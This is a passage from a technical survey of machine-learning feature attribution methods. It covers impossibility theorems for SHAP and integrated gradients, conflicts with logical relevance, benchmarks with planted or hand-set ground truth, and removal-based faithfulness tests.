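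Independent blocks of features also help with Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that PermutationSHAP finds the exact total for each block from a single random order when the model's output is a sum of parts that share no features. For a thousand inputs, that takes about a thousand evaluations. Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property. Neither method requires the blocks to be specified in advance, but someone reading the scores needs to know them, because the individual scores within a block can still be wrong.

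## Proofs about what attributions can and cannot reveal

More samples reduce estimation error, but even exact scores can leave a user's question unanswered. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at the answer.

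### Different models with the same scores

The proof uses two properties, completeness and linearity. When the baseline is a sample, completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. A method is linear if it treats the parts of an additive model separately. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature *j* must get the same score as if f_j were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix every score in such a model:

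$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X'_j)]$$

The score depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope at the input, which the applicant wants to know.

Suppose two models share a feature *t* with value 1 and baseline 0. Model A outputs *t*. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as *t* goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope −1 and passes through 1 at *t* = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature scores 1 in both. But a slight increase in *t* from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's. Adding the same functions of other features to both models keeps their scores identical, however many inputs there are.

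A score of zero is no easier to interpret. The feature gets a score of 0 under both the constant model 1 and the model |2t − 1|, but the second has slope 2 at the input. In general, one cannot infer from Shapley values near zero that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this inference about an eligibility criterion's effect on patients' survival.

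The general proof works like the example. For any behaviour near the input and any target score, we can change the model outside that neighbourhood until its baseline average produces the target. If the baseline is the training data, a single training row outside the neighbourhood is enough.

Now suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Models A and B have identical scores, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability τ for both. The answer is correct for B with probability τ and for A with probability 1 − τ. The two success rates therefore add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss that ignored the model. In the terms of the theorem,

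$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the success rate on the worst model of its kind.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity (integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions). The theorem's proof depends on this, so the theorem does not show that the two properties are incompatible. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result for the interventional version of SHAP. They expect a similar result for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof.

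### Which models the theorem covers

The model class must contain the bent models. For a question about one feature, these models behave as required near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent them.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is constant. A feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline average, so dividing by that difference recovers the weight. Monotone models, whose output can only rise or only fall as a given feature increases, are also exempt. With a single baseline point, the sign of a non-zero score shows the direction of the feature's effect if the user knows whether the feature lies above or below the baseline. Limiting the slope alone does not exempt a model, because the proof also holds for models with small slopes.

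The argument hardly depends on the number of inputs. Models A and B have one input each, and adding a thousand more does not change it. For a question about *k* features together, the proof requires a class with up to 2^k linear pieces, or 1,024 for ten features. The model in the proof is still a sum of one-feature functions, and a network can represent each of them with a few units. Grouping pixels into regions, which reduces sampling error, therefore does not remove this limit.

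The gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes A from B, with values of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes. In their proof, they choose the size of the change after fixing the model. A single size works for a whole class of models only if there is a limit on how sharply those models can curve. For example, the function Kt² has zero gradient at *t* = 0 for every *K*, but a large enough *K* makes the output rise by any chosen amount within a fixed distance.

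### What happens with typical models

The theorem measures success on the worst model in a class, so it gives no failure rate for the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated a rate for one simple family, the one-input models axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models, provided that the baseline has mean zero and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. For n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the signs conflict for 31% of models.

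They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the output responded. They tried to predict two things from the attribution scores: whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples near the input did much better on some tabular datasets, but only about as well as guessing on images.

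The test of direction was unnecessarily harsh. It predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever the feature's score exceeded a threshold, a rule that fails even for linear models. With a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0, a feature whose value is −0.5 gets a score of −0.5, although raising it raises the output. A user who knew the baseline would correct for this. The flaw probably explains some of the poor results for SHAP and integrated gradients. It would also explain why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since few values then lie below the baseline.

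The gap between tables and images is weak evidence about *d* because the networks differed in kind as well as in number of inputs. Most of the tables had roughly ten features, and the images had far more pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the models trained on tables were closer to linear.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend naming the question first and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. For example, running a loan model once with an applicant's current income and once with a specific higher income shows whether that increase would change the decision, without any need for an attribution.

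A broader question is whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere when *k* features each increase by up to δ. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* times the largest change in any feature. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate the model at *n* random points in the range and report an effect if any of them raises the output. If there is no rise, this never gives a false alarm. If there is one, they calculate that the chance of finding it is

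$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{k}\right)^{n}$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, a 90% chance of detection takes five calls for one feature and about 22,000 for ten. Bilodeau and colleagues round the second figure to 20,000.

These counts are too low when the output peaks at the edge of the range, because the edge cuts off half of the detectable region in each dimension. The number of calls for ten features then rises to about 22 million. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem. Every point is within 0.0084 of a grid point in each feature, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 calls are certain to find the rise.

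For 20 features, the same grid needs about 3.5 billion calls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Direct queries therefore suit questions about a few features at a time. Checking a thousand features one by one takes 3,000 calls on this grid, but it misses effects that appear only when several features change together.

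### When an irrelevant feature scores highest

Other proofs compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any value from it would lose the guarantee.

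One of their models outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee an output of 0. However, the Shapley value of x₃ is 0.125 when the baseline is all eight possible inputs, weighted equally.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Its example is a model of four yes/no features that outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. The model is like an alarm that sounds when it has power (x₁ = 0) and exactly one of three sensors fires. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm has power but no sensor fires, so the output is 0.

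The three silent sensors guarantee silence with or without power, and no smaller set of values does. The sensors are therefore relevant and the power is irrelevant. Triggering any one sensor would set off the alarm, but cutting the power would change nothing.

For the Shapley values, the value function averages the output over all settings of the features outside a coalition. The sensors are interchangeable, so only the number of sensors in the coalition matters.

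| Sensors held at 0 | Average output, x₁ free | Average output, x₁ held at 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order of the four features, x₁ is equally likely to follow zero, one, two or three sensors. Its Shapley value is therefore the plain average of the last column, 11/64 or 0.172. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each sensor gets

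$$\frac{1}{3}\left(-\frac{3}{16} - \frac{11}{64}\right) = -\frac{23}{192} \approx -0.120$$

The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. The sensors have smaller scores because each sensor's effects partly cancel. Learning that one sensor is silent slightly raises the average output when nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1/2 to 0 when everything else is known.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. This happened in 0.16% of predictions across all the functions. A milder conflict, in which an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, occurred in 62% of the functions. These percentages give every possible function equal weight, so they are not failure rates for trained models.

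For larger inputs, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such a function exists for every *d* of four or more. Their construction extends the alarm to d − 1 sensors, and the irrelevant feature's score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \frac{d+1}{2^d}\right)$$

With 100 features, this is 0.01, while each sensor scores about −0.0001. The irrelevant feature's score is thus 99 times a sensor's in magnitude at d = 100, up from 1.4 times at d = 4. But the function also becomes stranger, since it outputs 1 for only 99 of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. The proof shows that the problem can occur at any size, but not how often it does.

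### Do the two standards conflict?

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. They suggest this is because Shapley values use every coalition of features, including some that an explanation should exclude.

One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Logical relevance identifies the values that guarantee the output. Shapley values divide the change from the average output, 3/16, to the actual output, 0, among the features. Learning that the alarm has power doubles the average output to 3/8, so a positive score for x₁ is correct. Shapley's condition that a useless feature gets zero covers only features that make no difference in any coalition, so it does not apply to x₁.

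The reply justifies the mathematics but not the common practice of ranking features by absolute score and treating the top one as the reason for the prediction. Anyone following that practice here would conclude that the power supply is the main reason for the silence. Keeping the signs would help here, since only the sensors have negative scores, but it doesn't work in general. In about 12% of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign for some input.

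The ranking also depends on the baseline. Marques-Silva and Huang weight all inputs equally, so the alarm lacks power in half of the baseline cases. If it instead has power in 95% of them and the features stay independent, the score of x₁ falls to 0.017, while each sensor scores about −0.124. Logical relevance is the same under both baselines because it is defined over every possible input, however rare.

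Because of that independence, logical relevance cannot separate common cases from nearly impossible ones or measure the size of an effect. In a majority vote among 1,001 yes/no inputs that are all 1, any 501 of them guarantee the result, so all 1,001 are relevant. They would all still be relevant if some inputs were almost always 1 and others almost never, although a user might well want to know which inputs made this vote unusual.

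## Experiments where the right answer is known

The theorems about slopes and logical relevance describe worst cases. Researchers test how attribution methods do on particular models by building a task in which they already know which features matter, then comparing the methods' scores with the known answer. But an answer can be known in different senses, and several disputes about these experiments come from confusing these senses.

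### Known data and known models

In the usual design, a researcher chooses a rule for generating data, such as letting two of ten features determine the label. The researcher then generates a few thousand examples, trains a model on them and expects the attributions to single out those two features. However, the model may have learned a different rule.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy. They then found that the network used only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed the network used both would have given a lower score to an attribution method that correctly ignored the centre.

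The right answer in a benchmark can also be ambiguous before any model is trained. *Learning to Explain* (2018) includes a "switch" task, in which the first feature is drawn from one of two bell curves. Features 2 to 5 generate the label if it is drawn from one curve, and features 6 to 9 do if it is drawn from the other. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that the curves overlap around zero, where all eight features can count as important.

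Researchers can instead use a model whose workings they know, either because it is simple enough to read or because they wrote it. Some benchmarks use both designs. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) provides the predictive function for one set of tasks. For another set, with four features, the researchers trained tree ensembles and chose target importances such as 4, 2, 1 and 0 to match the intended ranking.

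Even when the model is known, a feature's contribution can be defined in more than one way. *OpenXAI* (2022) tests methods on logistic regression and treats the coefficients as the right answer. Gradients score 1.000 for ordering pairs of features correctly, against 0.503 for random scores. Their score is perfect by construction, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. Integrated gradients also scores 1.000, which is only possible if the software leaves out the usual multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. Correct Shapley values also depend on that distance, so they would count as errors on this benchmark.

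### Planted features in images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) assumed only that the correct map, whatever it looks like, should change when the network does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which projects activity in a late layer back onto the image. The near-identical guided backpropagation maps mentioned earlier changed noticeably only when the randomization reached the lowest layers.

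This check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good, since one that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Even a failure needs careful interpretation, because an untrained convolutional network still responds to edges, so a faithful attribution map of it may look rather like the photograph.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tests gradients on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit in one block and an uninformative pattern in the other. The digit can be in the top or bottom block, and an accurate attribution should highlight only that block. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and explain that the network has to detect digits in both positions, so the gradient for every image also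 reflects its sensitivity to the position without the digit. When they always put the digit on top, the leakage disappeared.

The gradient describes the network accurately here, because drawing part of a digit in the uninformative block could well change the output. But it doesn't show which block determined this prediction.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) forced trained networks to use a planted feature. They reassigned the labels of real data so that the original content no longer predicted them, then added a manipulation, such as a watermark, that did predict them. If two labels are random with respect to the content, a network that ignores the manipulation will average 50% accuracy on new images, so a network that reaches 95% must be using it. Zhou and colleagues found shortcomings in saliency maps, attention weights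 and rationales (short extracts that a text model selects as its evidence).

Zhang and colleagues list this work among benchmarks that cannot guarantee what the network has learned. That criticism is only partly fair to Zhou and colleagues' design. High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but the network may rely on only one corner of it. A method that highlights only that corner would then score badly against the watermark's full outline.

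Casper and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with planted triggers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an image classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared, then checked whether attribution maps located the trigger. Most methods scored no better than a blank image. However, a blank image is hard to beat if the score averages errors over all pixels. For a trigger that covers 2% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a faint background of 0.05 elsewhere has an average error of 0.049, even though a person would find it far more useful. The result is still a problem for anyone who needs clean maps, but it doesn't show that most maps contained no information about the trigger.

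### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about training by setting the weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with several coloured patches on a plain background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and is built from ordinary network units. To recognise a whole number *N*, it first computes

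$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

which is 1 if the whole number *x* exceeds *i* and 0 otherwise. Then I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x) is 1 only when x = N. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour exactly, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every patch pixel affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally. Pixels of the colour under explanation count in its favour, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it.

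Zhang and colleagues gave each map an F₁ score, which combines the share of its attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels the map covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, ignoring signs | Passes |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative scores separately | Fails |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion, baseline colour (0, 0, 0) | Fail |
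| Integrated gradients and occlusion, true background colour (20, 20, 20) | Pass |
| LIME, regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fails |
| LIME, regions from the SAM segmentation model | Passes |

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. It also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour when explaining a normally trained network's output for a photograph. This suggests the same error, but the correct signs are not known in that case.

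The baseline result is the most striking, because (0, 0, 0) is black and (20, 20, 20) is nearly black. A user who kept the common default of pure black would get a failing map, and a real photograph has no true background colour to use instead.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check tests that evaluate attribution methods by inserting or deleting pixels in order of their scores. They ranked the methods by each test and by the known answer, then compared the rankings. The correlation with the known-answer ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47.

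Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. The biggest difference is probably the colour detectors, which respond to a single RGB value and not at all to a value one step away. This makes the output far more jagged than one would expect from a network trained on photographs, which could exaggerate both the sign errors and the sensitivity to the baseline.

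### Salience or information about the target

In a case from 2019, a classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. A map made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers, highlighted the watermark, and many people regard this as proof that attribution finds shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

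Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images have a translucent watermark over part of the picture, so the watermark helps predict the label. In the balanced version, half of the images of each animal have the watermark, so it doesn't help predict the label. The third version has no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations.

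The confounded networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image) was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps for every test image, with and without the watermark, using five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. If attributions reflect what helps predict the label, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks.

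The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it for all three kinds of network. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. When the networks trained without watermarks were included, the training version explained 8% to 31%, because those networks gave the watermark the highest scores of all. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, also gave higher values to the watermark.

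A bright watermark on one of these maps is very weak evidence that the network relies on it to tell the classes apart, so the 2019 map could have looked much the same even if the network had not learned a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that attributions are largely independent of the model. Their evidence is weaker here, because a watermark can affect a network's output without predicting the label. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 on balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their output. A balanced network may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, which Clark and colleagues call suppression. A faithful map could therefore give the watermark a high score for both kinds of network. The comparison also used absolute scores. In a confounded network, the watermark should push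 the output consistently towards "dog", and signed scores might have shown this.

A second experiment reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave watermarked areas lower scores than the same areas without the watermark, as did integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermarked areas higher scores.

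Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that many attributions follow raw pixel values, but the choice of baseline may explain most of the effect. Integrated gradients normally uses a baseline of zero, which means black under the usual code and white under the reversed one. A bright watermark is far from black and close to white, so its score drops under the reversed code. Their third experiment fits either explanation. They used 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and made some lighter or darker overall. For every method except deconvolution, the lightness channel got a larger share of the scores in lighter images, whatever the network had learned about lightness.

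If the baseline is the cause, using the unmarked copy of the image as the baseline would partly fix the problem. Integrated gradients would then give zero to every pixel outside the watermark, and the remaining scores would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. Averaged over many cats and dogs, that total should show whether the watermark pushes the output towards "dog". However, subtracting the network's output on the unmarked copy from its output on the marked copy gives the same total without any attribution.

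### Noise features in tables

Researchers can generate tabular features with any statistical structure. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), which introduced XAI-BENCH, varies the correlation between features. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME performed up to about 90% worse.

This is unsurprising, because LIME ignores correlations between features when it samples its copies. Two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99 typically differ by about 0.14, but by about 1.4 in LIME's copies. In about 84% of the copies, the difference falls outside the range that contains 95% of real rows, so LIME mostly describes how the model behaves on data it will rarely, if ever, receive.

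*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) hides a few predictive features among random decoys. In one task the positive examples form a ring in two dimensions, and another is XOR, where neither feature alone predicts the label. The methods based on deep networks could not recover the predictive features once they were diluted among noisy ones. The attributions may not be at fault, because a network that never learned XOR would produce the same failure.

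*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on three tasks with 20 features, 5,000 rows and three classes. The linear task and the sparse nonlinear task each have 15 noise features, and the third, built from products of features, has 14. The right answer for each feature is the slope of the label-generating formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. *OpenXAI* uses the plain coefficients instead.

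Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies each gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training data, which strengthens the directions the network commonly uses. The table gives the share of the total absolute score that each method assigned to noise features, which should be zero.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
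| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The first row is simple arithmetic, added for comparison. On the interaction task, LIME was only slightly better than giving every feature the same score, and SHAP assigned half its total attribution to features that had nothing to do with the labels.

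These shares may not all be errors. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted the randomly noisy training labels perfectly but got only about 85% of new examples right. To memorise noisy labels, a network has to tell individual rows apart, and the noise features help with that. The SHAP values could therefore reflect a real dependence on those features in the network, even though the formula that generated the data has none. AGOP-IxG might then look better because it averages away the network's oddities, so that its attributions match the data more closely but the model less closely. One could check whether the networks depend on the noise features by shuffling those features and measuring how much the outputs change.

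Katakam credits the low noise share to the step that drops weak gradient directions. This can't be the main reason on the interaction task, because the matrix kept 19 of 20 directions there. The weighting of the remaining directions is probably the main reason on that task.

The benchmark also reports rank correlations with the right answer, and these look worse than they are. All the noise features tie at zero in the true list, while a method gives each of them a slightly different score. If *t* of the *d* features tie in this way, even a perfect ranking of the others reaches only

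$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{d^3 - d}}$$

The maximum score on the linear task is 0.76, so AGOP-IxG (0.71), LIME (0.70) and SHAP (0.64) all came fairly close to it. On the sparse task, each class's formula involves only two or three features. If the true list covers only the class being explained, the maximum is 0.52 or 0.62, and AGOP-IxG and SHAP both scored about 0.51.

The same formula shows that comparing scores across different values of *d* can be misleading. With five informative features among 1,000, the maximum is 0.12, so even a perfect method would appear to get much worse as noise features were added.

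### Experiments that vary the number of inputs

The benchmarks so far mostly test methods at one input size, *d*. Few experiments vary *d*, and those described here usually change something else at the same time.

The most direct experiment is in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), which compares explanations with the true effects of features in 2,000 synthetic models. The true effects are known because the models are formulas. The models have different numbers of features, interactions, nonlinear terms and unused variables. The explanations disagreed more with the true effects when models had more features, more interactions, or more features in each interaction. SHAP came closest to the true effects overall.

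LIME seemed to improve as features were added, but only because it failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, leaving the simpler ones at high *d*. Having less data per feature may also have contributed to the general decline. Each model had 500√*d* samples, so a model with four features had 250 per feature and one with 100 features had 50.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compares five features with ten. It runs LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs to a random forest and measures whether the feature rankings are stable, not whether they are correct. Rankings were generally more stable with five features, but the true coefficients were also further apart, and features with closer scores swap ranks more easily however many features there are. The coefficients were evenly spaced over a fixed range, such as 0.4 to 1, so neighbouring coefficients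 were 0.15 apart with five features and 0.07 apart with ten.

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, tested many more features. They took measurements of 4,896 proteins and 138 small molecules from 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza, and added as many as 4,000 pure-noise features to the small-molecule data. At each noise level, they trained a network ten times and compared its SHAP ranking of the original features with the ranking from networks trained without added noise.

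Agreement fell steadily as Claborne and colleagues added noise features, but it stayed fairly high. How fast it fell depended on the network. With 128-unit layers for the proteins, rankings were more stable when they resized the layers to match the inputs, but accuracy dropped. With 512-unit layers, rankings were more stable when the sizes stayed fixed.

In this experiment, we know only that the noise features are irrelevant. Nobody knows the correct ranking of the real molecules, so the experiment measures consistency. The networks themselves must also have changed. Among 4,000 noise features measured on 60 samples, the strongest chance correlation with infection would typically be about 0.47. A network could easily use such a feature, and accurate attributions would then change too.

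Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, report the steepest decline. On synthetic data with 50 features, the correlation between their method's scores and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.13 over ten repetitions. But ExplainerPFN never queries the model it explains. It is a pretrained network that estimates Shapley values from a table of inputs and predictions, using patterns learned from its own training data. That data came from random graphs with mostly two to ten variables, so 50 features is well outside its usual training range. Fonseca and Stoyanovich attribute the decline to structural complexity and not merely to the number of features.

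On smaller synthetic tables, with 2 to 20 features, they also tested a method that is given ten correct explanations before it predicts the rest. It typically became more accurate as features were added. This trend is weak evidence about SHAP and LIME because, unlike that method, they query the model.

The evidence on *d* is therefore thinner than the calculations of sampling error might suggest. The 2021 experiment supports the expected direction, but none of these studies isolates the number of inputs well enough to estimate a rate. A better test would keep the known model fixed, add inputs that it provably ignores, and give each method the same number of model calls per input.

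### Do the results carry over to real tasks?

The standard objection to these experiments is that synthetic tasks are unlike real ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that their test only needs to find failures. If a method's developers claim that it works for any network of a certain kind, a single failure on such a network refutes the claim. The logic is sound, but few users need a method that works on every network. A bank wants to know whether the method works on its own credit model, and a failure on a colour-counting network may have no bearing on that.

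Fonseca and Stoyanovich measured how 500 of their synthetic datasets differed from 11 real ones. The average correlation between features was 0.14 in the synthetic data and 0.27 in the real, and the real features were more than twice as skewed. ExplainerPFN performed consistently well on the synthetic data but erratically on the real data. Since XAI-BENCH shows that correlation can badly degrade LIME's performance, benchmarks with independent features probably overstate how well it works.

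Rankings of methods may not transfer either. AGOP-IxG had the lowest noise share on all three of Katakam's synthetic tasks. On two real datasets, where Katakam had to test the methods by removing features and retraining, the five methods scored nearly the same, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset. These results don't contradict each other, because the removal test evaluates an average ranking over many rows rather than single explanations. But the synthetic ranking would be little help in choosing a method for a real table.

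Planting a feature in real data, as Zhou, Casper and Clark and their colleagues did, keeps most of the realism. But the planted features are usually compact and easy to see, whereas one hospital's scans might differ from another's by a slight overall change in contrast. Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment is the closest to that case, and its scores mostly followed how light the image was.

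## Removal tests on trained models

Most trained models have neither a planted feature nor hand-set weights, so researchers have no known answer to compare the scores with. They usually test attributions on these models by removing features. If the scores are faithful, removing high-scoring features should change the output more than removing others.

### How the tests work

Deletion is the most widely used version, according to *EvalAttAI* (2023). A researcher ranks the features by attribution score and overwrites them from the top down, a few at a time, with an arbitrary value such as black or the average colour. After each step, the researcher runs the model again and plots its output against the fraction of features overwritten. The area under this curve is the deletion score. A low score is good because it means the output fell early.

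Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a high area is good. Some researchers also delete the lowest-scoring features first, but *READ* (2026), which tests attributions for video models, points out that deleting the lowest-scoring regions leaves the same regions as inserting the rest. *READ* therefore omits this test and summarises each method's result as the insertion area minus the deletion area. It removes regions in two ways, by replacing them with the average of the clip or by dropping them so that the model receives a shorter sequence.

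Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures common in research on text, use a fixed number of top features instead of a curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when those features are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain and, despite its name, should be small.

All four measures depend only on how the scores rank the features. Infidelity also depends on their size. It picks random sets *S* of features to remove and compares the sum of their scores with the actual drop in output:

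$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Zero is the best possible value. The general definition also allows other changes to the input, such as added noise.

### A five-feature example

Take the model

$$f = 0.5\cdot\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3 + 0.2\,x_4$$

with a fifth input that it ignores. All five inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 when everything is removed. The first two inputs are redundant, since either one alone supplies the full 0.5.

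The Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0), which gives the order x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅. Deleting the features in this order produces the outputs 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.42. A sparser list, (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0), assigns all of the shared 0.5 to x₁. In this list x₂ and x₅ tie, and placing x₂ first gives the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂, x₅. The control is the average over all 120 possible orders.

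| Order | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) | Comprehensiveness, top 3 (high is good) | Sufficiency, top 3 (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sparse list | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random, average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both lists beat the control on every measure, but the Shapley order scores better on deletion and comprehensiveness, while the sparse list scores better on insertion and sufficiency. Destroying the prediction requires removing both redundant features early, whereas rebuilding it requires only one of them, so adding the other wastes a step. *EvalAttAI* reports a similar conflict on images, where maps that did well on deletion did badly on insertion and vice versa. Redundancy alone can cause this conflict, even when the model's outputs are sensible on every altered input.

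The control has to be an average over random orders. In this example, a single random order can have an area anywhere from 0.42 to 0.76 on either test, so it could match the best or worst possible result.

### When the altered input looks like nothing in the data

Unlike the five-feature model, which is a formula equally valid for any input, a trained network has learned only from realistic inputs. Removing features may therefore change its output because the resulting input is unlike the training data, regardless of what information was lost. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, erratic responses to unfamiliar colours were enough to reduce the insertion test's agreement with the known answer to almost nothing.

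*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black does not remove the evidence for "black cat" and may add to it. Also, no photograph in the training data has half its area blacked out, so training did not determine how the classifier should respond to such an image.

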